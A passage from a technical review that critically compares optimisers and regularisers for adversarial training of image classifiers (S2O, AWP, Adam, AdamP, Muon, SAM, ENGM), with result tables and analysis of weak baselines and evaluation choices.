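The margin error counts training images on which the correct class does not outscore the others by a set margin, $\omega$ is the chance that the bound fails, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If each weight has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, and the initial distribution has the same width and is centred at zero, KL is $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/(2s^2)$. A network with the same $\lVert\theta\rVert$ that tolerates twice as much noise therefore has a quarter of the divergence.

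The bound is vacuous for networks of practical size. To bring the last term below 0.5 with 50,000 images, KL must be under about 780, which limits the length of the weight vector to $40s$. Noise on ResNet-18's 11 million weights has a total length of about $3{,}300s$, so the network would have to keep nearly the same scores under noise about 80 times as long as its weight vector. The theory supports a preference for flatness but does not show that the small differences in flatness between real training runs affect their test error.

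### S2O

Jin and colleagues extend this theory to correlated noise. Their method, second-order statistics optimisation (S2O), builds on a conference paper of 2022. For $\ell_2$ attacks on a ReLU network, they prove that robust test error exceeds robust margin error on the training set by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,\Phi-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(\cdot)}{\gamma^2n}}.$$

Here $B$ is the maximum length of an input, $\gamma$ is the margin, and $R_l$ is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$. The factor $\Phi$ grows with the size of the weight matrices and with the largest correlations between their rows and between their columns. The last logarithm depends only on the number of layers, the number of images and the confidence level. Jin and colleagues conclude that lowering the correlations should improve robustness.

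The bound gives no reason to expect networks with correlated weights to generalise worse, because the noise is introduced only for the proof and can be chosen without correlations for any trained network. With uncorrelated noise, every $R_l$ is the identity matrix, so $\ln\det R_l$ reaches its maximum of zero and the correlation factors in $\Phi$ are as small as possible. This gives the older bound for independent noise, which holds for every network and is never larger than the bound for correlated noise.

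The training method also lies several approximations away from the theorem. Jin and colleagues replace the determinants and largest correlations with the sum of the squared entries of $R_l$. They estimate $R_l$ from the inverse curvature of the loss, keep only the part that depends on the activations entering the layer, and apply it to the last layer alone. If $C$ is the average of $aa^\top$ over the images, where $a$ contains these activations, S2O computes

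$$A_{ij}=\frac{(C^{-1})_{ij}}{\sqrt{(C^{-1})_{ii}(C^{-1})_{jj}}}$$

and adds $\lambda(\lVert A_{\text{natural}}\rVert_F^2+\lVert A_{\text{adversarial}}\rVert_F^2)$ to the loss. The subscript $F$ means that the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. If two units have a correlation of 0.5, this sum is 2.5, and without correlation it is 2. The penalty thus discourages units from carrying the same information. S2O changes the loss, and in these experiments momentum SGD still updates the weights.

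An epoch of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 took 368 seconds with S2O and 309 without, an increase of 19%. Using only the adversarial images for the penalty cut this to 340 seconds and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by just 0.1 points. Jin and colleagues varied the penalty strength $\lambda$ on ResNet-18:

| $\lambda$ | AutoAttack | PGD-20, training images | PGD-20, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
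| 0 | 47.1 | 62.3 | 52.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.05 | 48.5 | 62.0 | 53.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 48.3 | 61.5 | 55.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 47.8 | 60.3 | 54.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 46.5 | 59.4 | 54.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 52.9 | 5.5 |

At $\lambda=0.1$, the setting for the main CIFAR-10 result, S2O gains 2.3 points under PGD-20 but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. At $\lambda=0.3$, it gains 1.5 points under PGD-20 but loses 0.6 under AutoAttack, so part of the improvement is false robustness that PGD-20 does not detect. The gap between training and test accuracy at $\lambda=0.3$ is just over half its original size, but two thirds of that reduction comes from lower training accuracy, so the gap is a poor measure of success.

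AutoAttack results in other settings were mostly positive:

| Network and data | Base method | Without S2O | With S2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | TRADES with AWP | 28.5 | 29.9 |
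| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| DeiT-S, Imagenette | PGD training | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, a million generated images | Published network | 61.0 | 61.4 |

ViT-B and DeiT-S are vision transformers, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Most gains are around a point, and Jin and colleagues do not report the variation between runs. For the last row, they trained an existing network for five more epochs with S2O and compared it with the published result, so the extra training may account for the 0.4-point gain. With TRADES, AWP alone improved robust accuracy more than S2O alone in all three settings they tested.

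### Objections to flatness as an explanation

The success of AWP does not establish that flat minima cause good generalisation, because sharpness depends on how the network is parameterised. In a ReLU network without normalisation, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights rises a hundredfold. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* cites a 2017 proof that such rescaling can make common measures of sharpness arbitrarily large, along with several studies that found little correlation between sharpness and generalisation. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) considers the scaling problem for average-case and worst-case measures of flatness in adversarially trained networks. A limit on weight perturbations avoids this problem only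 if it is relative to the size of each layer's weights.

Sharpness may also reflect the function a network has to learn. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks on artificial two-class problems and found that a tighter decision boundary could make the minimum sharper even when the network generalised perfectly. This probably applies to adversarial training, since Liu and colleagues measured higher maximum curvature in robust networks than in naturally trained ones. At best, flatness can help to compare networks trained for the same task against the same attack.

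It matters which loss is flat. The training loss hardly changed along the lines that Pan drew between robust and collapsed weights, so searching for flat regions of that loss would hardly have favoured the robust end. AWP with a multi-step attack flattens the loss under a stronger attack, which is a better target. But it also trains the network with gradients computed at shifted weights, which could reduce the memorisation of hard images even if the final minimum is not flat.

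## Adaptive and orthogonalised updates

AWP and sharpness-aware minimisation change the point at which training computes the gradient, then pass that gradient to an ordinary optimiser. Other methods change how the optimiser turns the gradient into a weight update. Adam and AdamW rescale each weight's update separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update's strength across the matrix's directions.

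### How Adam scales each weight

For each weight $\theta$ with gradient $g$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $s$, of its square:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad s\leftarrow\beta_2s+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt s+c}.$$

The tiny constant $c$ prevents division by zero, and a correction (omitted here) accounts for both averages starting at zero. If one weight always has a gradient of 0.01 and another always has a gradient of 1, the ratio $m/\sqrt s$ is 1 for both, so both move by $\eta$ per update. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ is much smaller than $\sqrt s$ and the weight hardly moves. The step therefore depends on how consistent the gradient is, and hardly at all on its size.

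This scaling interferes with weight decay. Under plain SGD, adding $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient shrinks every weight by the same fraction. Adam also divides that term by $\sqrt s$, so the first weight in the example would decay 100 times as fast as the second. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proposed this as a possible reason why Adam did worse than momentum SGD on image classification, and introduced AdamW, which applies weight decay separately.

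### Adam and AdamW under AutoAttack

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared optimisers on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8/255. Each run lasted 110 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 for momentum SGD and 0.0001 for Adam and AdamW.

| Network | Optimiser | Natural | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Momentum SGD | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
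| ResNet-18 | Adam | 83.2 | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-18 | AdamW | 81.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Momentum SGD | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Adam | 81.0 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AdamW | 80.7 | 50.3 | 45.8 |

AdamW trails momentum SGD by more than six points under AutoAttack on both networks. On ResNet-18, Adam's natural accuracy is slightly higher than momentum SGD's, so a test on unperturbed images would not have revealed the gap in robustness. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain gaps this large. When Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet five times with TRADES, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.1 points.

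The comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling each weight's update, because weight decay probably differed too. Pang and colleagues found robust accuracy very sensitive to weight decay. On the WideResNet with momentum SGD, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4% at a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.7% at 0.0002 and 52.2% at 0.0005, while natural accuracy stayed near 86%. If they kept their default of 0.0005 for AdamW, the usual implementation would shrink the weights by $0.0001\times0.0005$ per update, or about 0.2% over the whole run. Under momentum SGD, the decay per update is $\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$, 10,000 times as strong.

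AdamW would then have trained with almost no weight decay, and its 45.8% is close to what momentum SGD reached at the weakest setting. A fairer test would tune the learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser. Pang and colleagues limit their conclusion to learning rates cut in steps.

Batch size may matter as well. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) compares the two optimisers at many batch sizes in natural training of a vision transformer and a language model. SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 typically uses small batches of 128 and has noisier gradients than natural training, so these results suggest that SGD should do better there. They also suggest trying Adam with larger batches.

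*Generalist++* separates the two tasks more cleanly, with an ablation in which Adam helped the natural learner and hurt the adversarial ones. The learners share one architecture, and the method periodically copies a running average of all their weights back to each of them. A general fault in how Adam was used is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although its learning rate or weight decay could still have suited the natural task better.

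### Weak features

Yan and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Ma, Pan and Farahmand found that networks trained with SGD are less sensitive to input changes than networks trained with adaptive methods. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the SGD-trained networks' smaller Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change with its input. Their analysis concerns natural rather than adversarial training.

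A linear classifier shows how scaling each weight could cause this. Suppose that one input feature indicates the correct class with strength 1, and 100 others each indicate it with strength 0.01. From zero weights, the first gradient step gives weights in the ratio 1 to 0.01, while Adam's first step makes all the weights equal. Setting the largest weight to 1 in both cases gives:

| First step | Score for the correct class | Most that an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 can remove |
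|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| Adam | 2.00 | 10.1 |

Adam's classifier is more confident on unperturbed inputs, but a small attack overturns its decision because it relies on many weak features.

The example does not apply directly to adversarial training. An attack of size 0.1 reverses every feature of strength 0.01, so the adversarial gradient would push those weights back towards zero. Adam would also follow that gradient, but its steps stay large even when the gradient is small, so the weights might remain some distance from zero until the learning rate falls.

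### AdamP

*AdamP* (Heo, Chun and colleagues, 2020) traces another weakness of momentum-based optimisers, including Adam, to normalisation layers. The weights $w$ that feed such a layer are scale-invariant (their length does not affect the output), so an update changes the output only by turning $w$. With learning rate $\eta$, a step $p$ turns $w$ by roughly $\eta\lVert p\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$. Plain gradient steps are perpendicular to $w$ and gradually lengthen it, so later steps turn it less.

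Momentum makes the weights grow faster, because old gradients are not perpendicular to the current weights. Heo and colleagues show that, if the updates have the same lengths with and without momentum, the growth in squared length eventually becomes $1+2\beta/(1-\beta)$ times as large with momentum, or 19 times at $\beta=0.9$. This affects most of ResNet-18, since 95.5% of its parameters are scale-invariant.

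AdamP removes the part of Adam's step that lies along $w$:

$$q=p-\frac{\langle w,p\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

For example, let $w=(10,0)$, $p=(-3,4)$ and $\eta=1$. The ordinary update gives $(13,-4)$, which has length 13.6 and is 17 degrees from $w$. AdamP uses $q=(0,4)$ and gives $(10,-4)$, which has length 10.8 and is 22 degrees from $w$. AdamP applies the projection only where the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so parameters that are not scale-invariant keep the ordinary update. SGDP applies the same method to momentum SGD.

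Heo and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01:

| Training attack | Test attack | Adam | AdamP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255, PGD-10 | 56.6 | 66.3 | 9.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255, PGD-20 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 6.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 80/255 | $\ell_2$, 80/255, PGD-10 | 70.3 | 83.6 | 13.3 |
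| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255, PGD-20 | 39.5 | 42.4 | 2.9 |

The gains of more than nine points come from attacks weaker than the usual ones. After training at the standard size, 8/255, AdamP gains only 2.9 points and stays below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. The Adam baseline was also poor. In the last row its natural accuracy was 69.8%, against 85.7% for AdamP and 81.0% for Pang and colleagues' Adam run on the same architecture. Heo and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher, so AdamP may have partly compensated for a setting that did not suit Adam.

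AdamP also fits the idea that Adam suffers from too little weight decay, because its projection, like weight decay, limits the growth of $w$. In natural training on ImageNet without weight decay, the average weight norm rose by 8.7 with AdamW and by 1.7 with AdamP.

### Muon's update

Adam ignores how the weights of a layer fit together. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches by different amounts, its singular values. Muon accumulates the gradients $G$ of the matrix as momentum SGD does, then replaces the result $V$ with its polar factor, which keeps the directions of $V$ but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1:

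$$V_{t+1}=\beta V_t+G_t,\qquad W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta\,\mathrm{polar}(V_{t+1}).$$

Suppose that

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by 9 and the direction $(1,-1)$ by 1. Momentum SGD subtracts a multiple of $V$ and so acts nine times as strongly on the first direction. Adam, with steady gradients of these sizes, would subtract a multiple of

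$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which stretches $(1,1)$ by 2 and does nothing to $(1,-1)$. The polar factor is the identity matrix, so Muon acts equally on both. Scaling single weights can thus erase a weak direction that scaling the whole matrix would strengthen.

Computing singular values exactly at every update would take too long. Yan and colleagues use Newton–Schulz iteration, which divides $V$ by the square root of its sum of squared entries and then repeats

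$$X\leftarrow\tfrac32X-\tfrac12XX^{\top}X.$$

Each repetition changes a singular value $a$ to $\tfrac32a-\tfrac12a^3$. In the example the singular values start at 0.994 and 0.110. The smaller one reaches 0.71 after five repetitions and 0.999 after eight. A singular value that starts at 0.001 would reach only 0.008 after five repetitions, so in practice very weak directions stay weak.

In a layer with a single output, $W$ has one row and Muon divides $V$ by its length, much as SNGM normalises the mini-batch gradient. In larger layers, Muon can limit the effect of one extreme image. In a fully connected layer, a single image's gradient has only one nonzero singular value, and so only one singular direction. If no other image contributes to that direction, Muon gives it no more strength than any other direction, however large the gradient is. Unlike ENGM, Muon works on the averaged gradient,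 and it may amplify weak directions that contain mostly noise.

### The spectral-norm ceiling

The spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value, the most by which a layer can stretch its input. Muon's update has a spectral norm of at most 1, and weight decay removes a fixed fraction of $W$, so

$$\lVert W_{t+1}\rVert_2\le(1-\eta\lambda)\lVert W_t\rVert_2+\eta.$$

Growth and decay balance when the spectral norm reaches $1/\lambda$. Yan and colleagues conclude that the norm never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $1/\lambda$, apart from a small allowance for the inexact polar factor. They used a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0005$, which limits each layer's norm to about 2,000.

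They also prove that a network resists every permitted perturbation if its margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) exceeds a bound that contains the product of all the layers' spectral-norm ceilings. For 18 plain layers and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this bound is about $6\times10^{59}$. Even if every layer had a spectral norm of 2, it would be about 640,000. Yan and colleagues therefore describe the result as structural and not as a usable certificate.

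Across three networks and three optimisers, the largest spectral norm in any layer stayed between about 1 and 55, far below the ceiling of 2,000. Yan and colleagues describe the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but 55 is only about 40 times smaller than 2,000. A layer's norm could approach 2,000 only if thousands of updates pushed the weights in the same direction. If the updates were unrelated, growth and decay would balance at a typical singular value of $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, or about 32 at their learning rate of 1. For their vision transformers, which had an initial learning rate of 0.001, the learning rates of all updates add up to only about 14, so no spectral norm could rise by more than that.

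The ceiling separates Muon from AdamW less clearly than they suggest, because AdamW also bounds the spectral norm. At Adam's usual settings, the ratio $m/\sqrt s$ cannot exceed about 7.3. AdamW also shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per update, so no weight's magnitude can exceed the larger of its starting magnitude and $7.3/\lambda$. The resulting bound on the spectral norm grows with the size of the matrix and is much looser than Muon's.

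The ceiling's relevance to robustness is also unclear in networks with normalisation layers because, as Heo and colleagues point out, the length of most weights in a ResNet does not affect its output. Yan and colleagues' own measurements fit this objection, since AdamW had the smallest spectral norms of the three optimisers on PreActResNet-18 but the lowest robust accuracy.

They suggest that the balance among singular values may matter more. On that network, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest averaged about 5 across layers with Muon and was similar with SGD, but rose to about 50 with AdamW within 30 epochs. These results are consistent with this explanation, but a comparison of three optimisers cannot show that the ratio causes the difference in robustness.

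### The descent bound

The other main theorem concerns how much one Muon update lowers the adversarial loss $F$. It assumes that $F$ is smooth in the weights of one layer, with constant $M$. With an exact polar factor and no momentum, the bound is

$$F(W_{t+1})\le F(W_t)-\eta\lVert G\rVert_*+\frac{M\eta^2r}{2}.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert G\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of the gradient $G$, and $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values. The full theorem adds terms for the inexact polar factor and for the difference between $G$ and the accumulated gradient.

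Yan and colleagues claim that this guarantees a larger decrease per step than SGD does. Their assumption implies the opposite. With the best learning rate for each method, the guaranteed decreases are

$$\text{Muon: }\frac{\lVert G\rVert_*^2}{2Mr},\qquad\text{SGD: }\frac{\lVert G\rVert_F^2}{2M},$$

where $\lVert G\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values. The first can never exceed the second. For singular values of 9 and 1, Muon's guaranteed decrease is $25/M$ and SGD's is $41/M$. Muon could have the better guarantee if the loss were smooth in a different sense, with the size of a weight change measured by its spectral norm, but the theorem does not assume this.

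The theorem also assumes that the adversarial loss is smooth, so it does not account for jumps in the gradient or errors in the inner attack. It gives no rate of convergence to a stationary point. The exact polar factor has the same length however small the gradient is, so Muon needs a decaying learning rate to settle.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Yan and colleagues trained five networks for 100 epochs against a ten-step version of APGD, the attack with an automatic step size. The learning rate fell tenfold after one third and again after two thirds of training. The table gives accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack after $\ell_\infty$ training at 8/255:

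| Network | SGD, best | SGD, last | AdamW, best | AdamW, last | Muon, best | Muon, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.81 | 41.73 | 39.64 | 38.63 | 43.86 | 43.68 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.11 | 37.23 | 42.47 | 41.38 | 46.71 | 43.81 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.12 | 39.17 | 42.59 | 40.91 | 46.58 | 46.76 |
| ViT-B | 30.97 | 26.15 | 12.12 | 12.93 | 30.36 | 19.93 |
| ViT-L | 34.26 | 25.61 | 12.85 | 6.13 | 31.79 | 23.03 |

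Muon beats AdamW on every network. Its best checkpoint is more robust than SGD's on the two wide networks and less robust on the other three. By the end of training, Muon loses less accuracy than SGD on the convolutional networks, but on ViT-B it loses ten points, about twice as much as SGD.

Muon's advantage over AdamW on the transformers is weak evidence for Muon, because the models trained with AdamW barely learned the task. The best ViT-B checkpoint from AdamW classified only 17.9% of unperturbed images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. SGD could also fail, as in $\ell_1$ training of ViT-L, where its best checkpoint classified 24.7% of unperturbed images correctly, against 58.0% for Muon.

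Yan and colleagues also trained networks against a mixture of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks and counted an image as robust only if the network still classified it correctly under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At the best checkpoint, Muon and SGD had nearly the same robust accuracy on WideResNet-34-10, at 37.9% and 37.7%. On WideResNet-34-20, Muon reached 39.2% and SGD 36.5%. But by the end of that run, Muon's accuracy under $\ell_1$ attack had fallen from 47.7% to 11.1%, while its natural accuracy had risen to 86.5%.

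Muon adds little to the training time because generating the attacks takes up most of it. Training WideResNet-34-20 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks took 51 hours and 47 minutes with SGD and 52 hours and 29 minutes with Muon, an increase of 1.4%. Muon stores one accumulated gradient per weight, as momentum SGD does, while AdamW stores two averages.

Yan and colleagues also report that, on PreActResNet-18, Muon reached SGD's final level of robustness in about a third of the epochs. But SGD's learning rate stayed at its initial value until epoch 33, and robust accuracy usually jumps after the first cut. A shorter SGD run with an earlier cut might have reached that level as quickly as Muon did.

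### A weak SGD baseline

SGD's robust accuracy falls as the convolutional networks get larger, which is the reverse of what Pang and colleagues found:

| Network | SGD, Pang and colleagues | SGD, Yan and colleagues | Muon, Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 52.2 | 44.1 | 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 46.6 |

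The columns are not strictly comparable because the training attacks and schedules differ, but a gap of 8 to 12 points on the wide networks suggests that Yan and colleagues' settings did not suit SGD. Muon's 46.7% on WideResNet-34-10 is about what Pang and colleagues got with Adam.

The learning rate is the most likely cause. Yan and colleagues give an initial rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, without distinguishing between optimisers, whereas 0.1 is usual for momentum SGD. At a weight decay of 0.0005, Defazio's balance for normalised layers implies that each plain SGD update eventually changes the weights by about 3% at a rate of 1.0, compared with 1% at 0.1. A rate of 1.0 is reasonable for Muon, whose updates have a fixed size. Yan and colleagues do not report a search over learning rates for any optimiser, or the variation between random seeds.

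AdamW is very unlikely to have used the same learning rate. Its first update would have changed every weight by 1, giving the largest layers of PreActResNet-18 a spectral norm above 60, which is higher than any value plotted. The learning rate it actually used on these networks is therefore unclear.

The choice of checkpoint could also distort the results. Yan and colleagues selected the best checkpoint of each run by its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, even when they had trained the model against other attacks. When they trained WideResNet-34-10 with SGD against $\ell_1$ attacks, the selected checkpoint had 33.3% accuracy under $\ell_1$ attack, while the last checkpoint had 51.0%. Muon's lead under $\ell_1$ attack is 20 points at the best checkpoint but only 7 at the last.

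A smaller concern is that the test attack is unclear. Yan and colleagues name APGD as their default, but their $\ell_\infty$ figures for WideResNet-34-10 reappear, identical to two decimal places, in a comparison labelled AutoAttack. AutoAttack adds three attacks to APGD, so it would normally give slightly lower accuracy. The repeated figures are two to three points below those for a 100-step PGD attack on the same networks, so AutoAttack is the more plausible label. Muon led SGD by 2.9 points under that PGD attack and by 2.6 in the repeated figures, so its lead does not depend on a weak attack.

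They also attacked the wide networks with adversarial examples made for a different, naturally trained network. On the PGD examples, the WideResNet-34-10 trained with Muon had 79.8% accuracy and the one trained with SGD had 76.4%, but the Muon network's natural accuracy was already about three points higher. The examples lowered the accuracy of both networks by about the same amount, so the gap mainly reflects natural accuracy.

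### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment trained only ResNet-50, against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks jointly, and tested it on 2,000 validation images. SGD used an initial learning rate of 1.0, while Muon and AdamW needed 0.0001.

| Optimiser | Natural, best | $\ell_\infty$, best | $\ell_\infty$, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 56.02 | 22.22 | 8.40 |
| AdamW | 42.43 | 7.62 | 7.28 |
| Muon | 48.44 | 19.04 | 9.33 |

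SGD's best checkpoint leads Muon's by 3.2 points in robust accuracy and 7.6 in natural accuracy. With 2,000 images, each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about one point. All three networks ended training with less than 10% robust accuracy, so for SGD and Muon, early stopping affected robust accuracy far more than the choice of optimiser did. Yan and colleagues call this a pilot study and say Muon needs further tuning at this scale.

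### Muon against sharpness-aware minimisation

Yan and colleagues compared Muon with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at weights shifted uphill, on two of the networks:

| Network | Training and test | SAM, best | SAM, last | Muon, best | Muon, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 46.08 | 46.20 | 46.71 | 43.81 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Joint training, all three attacks | 40.64 | 40.52 | 37.89 | 37.09 |
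| ViT-B | $\ell_\infty$ | 28.08 | 28.52 | 30.36 | 19.93 |
| ViT-B | Joint training, all three attacks | 28.04 | 28.99 | 27.03 | 19.15 |

Muon's best checkpoint is slightly ahead of SAM's after $\ell_\infty$ training, but SAM's is ahead after joint training. SAM shows almost no robust overfitting in these runs, so it is ahead in every comparison at the last checkpoint. On ViT-B, however, SAM's best $\ell_\infty$ checkpoint had a natural accuracy of 51.7%, against 60.7% for Muon.

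SAM's extra gradient takes little time compared with a ten-step attack. An $\ell_2$ run on WideResNet-34-10 took 18.8 hours with SAM, 12% longer than the 16.8 hours with Muon. The two could also be combined, with Muon applying the gradient that SAM computes.

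## How far the reported gains hold

ENGM's lead of 2.5 points over momentum SGD under AutoAttack came from one network, one dataset and one training objective. To test it more widely, Dabouei and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, using a perturbation size of 8/255 throughout. On each dataset they used four objectives: the ordinary adversarial loss (the plain objective), TRADES, TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (listed below as AWP), and MART, which puts extra emphasis on misclassified images.

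| Dataset | Objective | Natural, SGD | Natural, ENGM | AutoAttack, SGD | AutoAttack, ENGM | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 84.70 | 83.44 | 46.77 | 49.24 | 2.47 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.40 | 82.33 | 47.85 | 50.07 | 2.22 | 2.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 83.68 | 83.03 | 48.29 | 50.48 | 2.19 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 82.98 | 83.10 | 50.12 | 51.93 | 1.81 | 1.52 |
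| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 57.75 | 56.91 | 24.45 | 26.60 | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.00 | 55.65 | 26.93 | 29.20 | 2.27 | 1.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.52 | 56.20 | 27.18 | 29.30 | 2.12 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 56.22 | 56.82 | 28.43 | 30.46 | 2.03 | 0.88 |
| TinyImageNet | Plain | 35.71 | 29.78 | 6.92 | 8.54 | 1.62 | 3.82 |
| TinyImageNet | TRADES | 37.26 | 36.30 | 10.95 | 12.65 | 1.70 | 2.75 |
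| TinyImageNet | MART | 37.06 | 36.53 | 10.08 | 12.99 | 2.91 | 3.11 |
| TinyImageNet | AWP | 36.13 | 36.81 | 13.09 | 16.02 | 2.93 | 2.85 |

ENGM has higher accuracy under AutoAttack in all twelve comparisons. Dabouei and colleagues report an average gain of 2.15 points, though the rows of their table average 2.20. On every dataset, ENGM also raises natural accuracy with AWP but lowers it with the other three objectives, usually by less than a point.

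The exception is plain training on TinyImageNet, where ENGM gains 1.6 points of robust accuracy and loses 5.9 points of natural accuracy. The threshold was tuned on CIFAR-10 and may clip too much on a dataset with 200 classes, although TRADES and MART lost a point or less with the same threshold. TRADES with momentum SGD beats plain training with ENGM on both robust and natural accuracy, so the choice of objective matters more here than the choice of optimiser.

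In the same table, adding AWP to TRADES raises CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points, adding ENGM raises it by 2.2, and adding both raises it by 4.1. The gains, in the same order, are 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1, 1.7 and 5.1 on TinyImageNet. The combined gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains, so ENGM and AWP probably correct different weaknesses. If there is only enough compute for one, AWP is a much better choice because it adds far less computation than exact ENGM.

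### Smaller perturbations

For $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 128/255, Dabouei and colleagues report an average gain of 1.16 points, about half the $\ell_\infty$ figure. They infer that ENGM helps more when perturbations are larger. The $\ell_2$ perturbations are indeed much smaller, since changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, as an $\ell_\infty$ attack can, gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, about 3.5 times the $\ell_2$ limit.

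Momentum SGD also gives a slightly larger distance to the decision boundary in natural training, but ENGM then takes the lead, which grows with the size of the training perturbation. Dabouei and colleagues attribute the natural-training result to the limited norm and variance of gradients on natural examples, but heavier clipping at a fixed threshold could produce the same trend.

Average distance to the decision boundary also overstates the gain. At 8/255, ENGM's average distance is 17% greater than momentum SGD's, but only 5% more test images survive AutoAttack. The average can rise because images that were already safe move further from the boundary, which doesn't protect those an attacker can still reach. The distances are also upper limits, because DeepFool, the attack used to measure them, finds a nearby point on the boundary that may not be the nearest.

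### A larger network

Dabouei and colleagues also tested WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with AWP and a threshold of 10.4. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 56.17% with momentum SGD and 57.45% with ENGM, a gain of 1.28 points. Natural accuracy rose from 85.36% to 86.12%. N-ENGM, a less compute-intensive approximation, reached 57.11% under AutoAttack. It achieved almost three quarters of ENGM's gain, compared with about half on ResNet-18 with plain training.

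The momentum SGD figure matches the 56.2% that Jin and colleagues give for the same method, so it is probably a published result and not a new run, which makes the comparison less secure. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, could not reproduce the published AWP results with the original code. Their three runs averaged 55.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. ENGM's gain over that baseline would be larger, at 1.9 points, but the two networks would still come from different groups with different training code.

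### How reweighting can deceive PGD

N-ENGM and A-ENGM work by multiplying each image's loss by a weight, and other methods that reweight images have a bad record under strong attacks. The best-known case is *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). Its premise is that a network has too little capacity to fit every adversarial image, so training should concentrate on images close to the decision boundary. It measures closeness by the number of PGD steps $\kappa_i$ that the attack needs before the network misclassifies image $i$. With $K$ steps in all and a constant $\lambda$, the weight is

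$$w_i\propto1+\tanh\Big(\lambda+5\Big(1-\frac{2\kappa_i}{K}\Big)\Big).$$

If $\lambda=0$ and $K=10$, an image that the network misclassifies after one step gets about 400 times the weight of one that it misclassifies only after eight.

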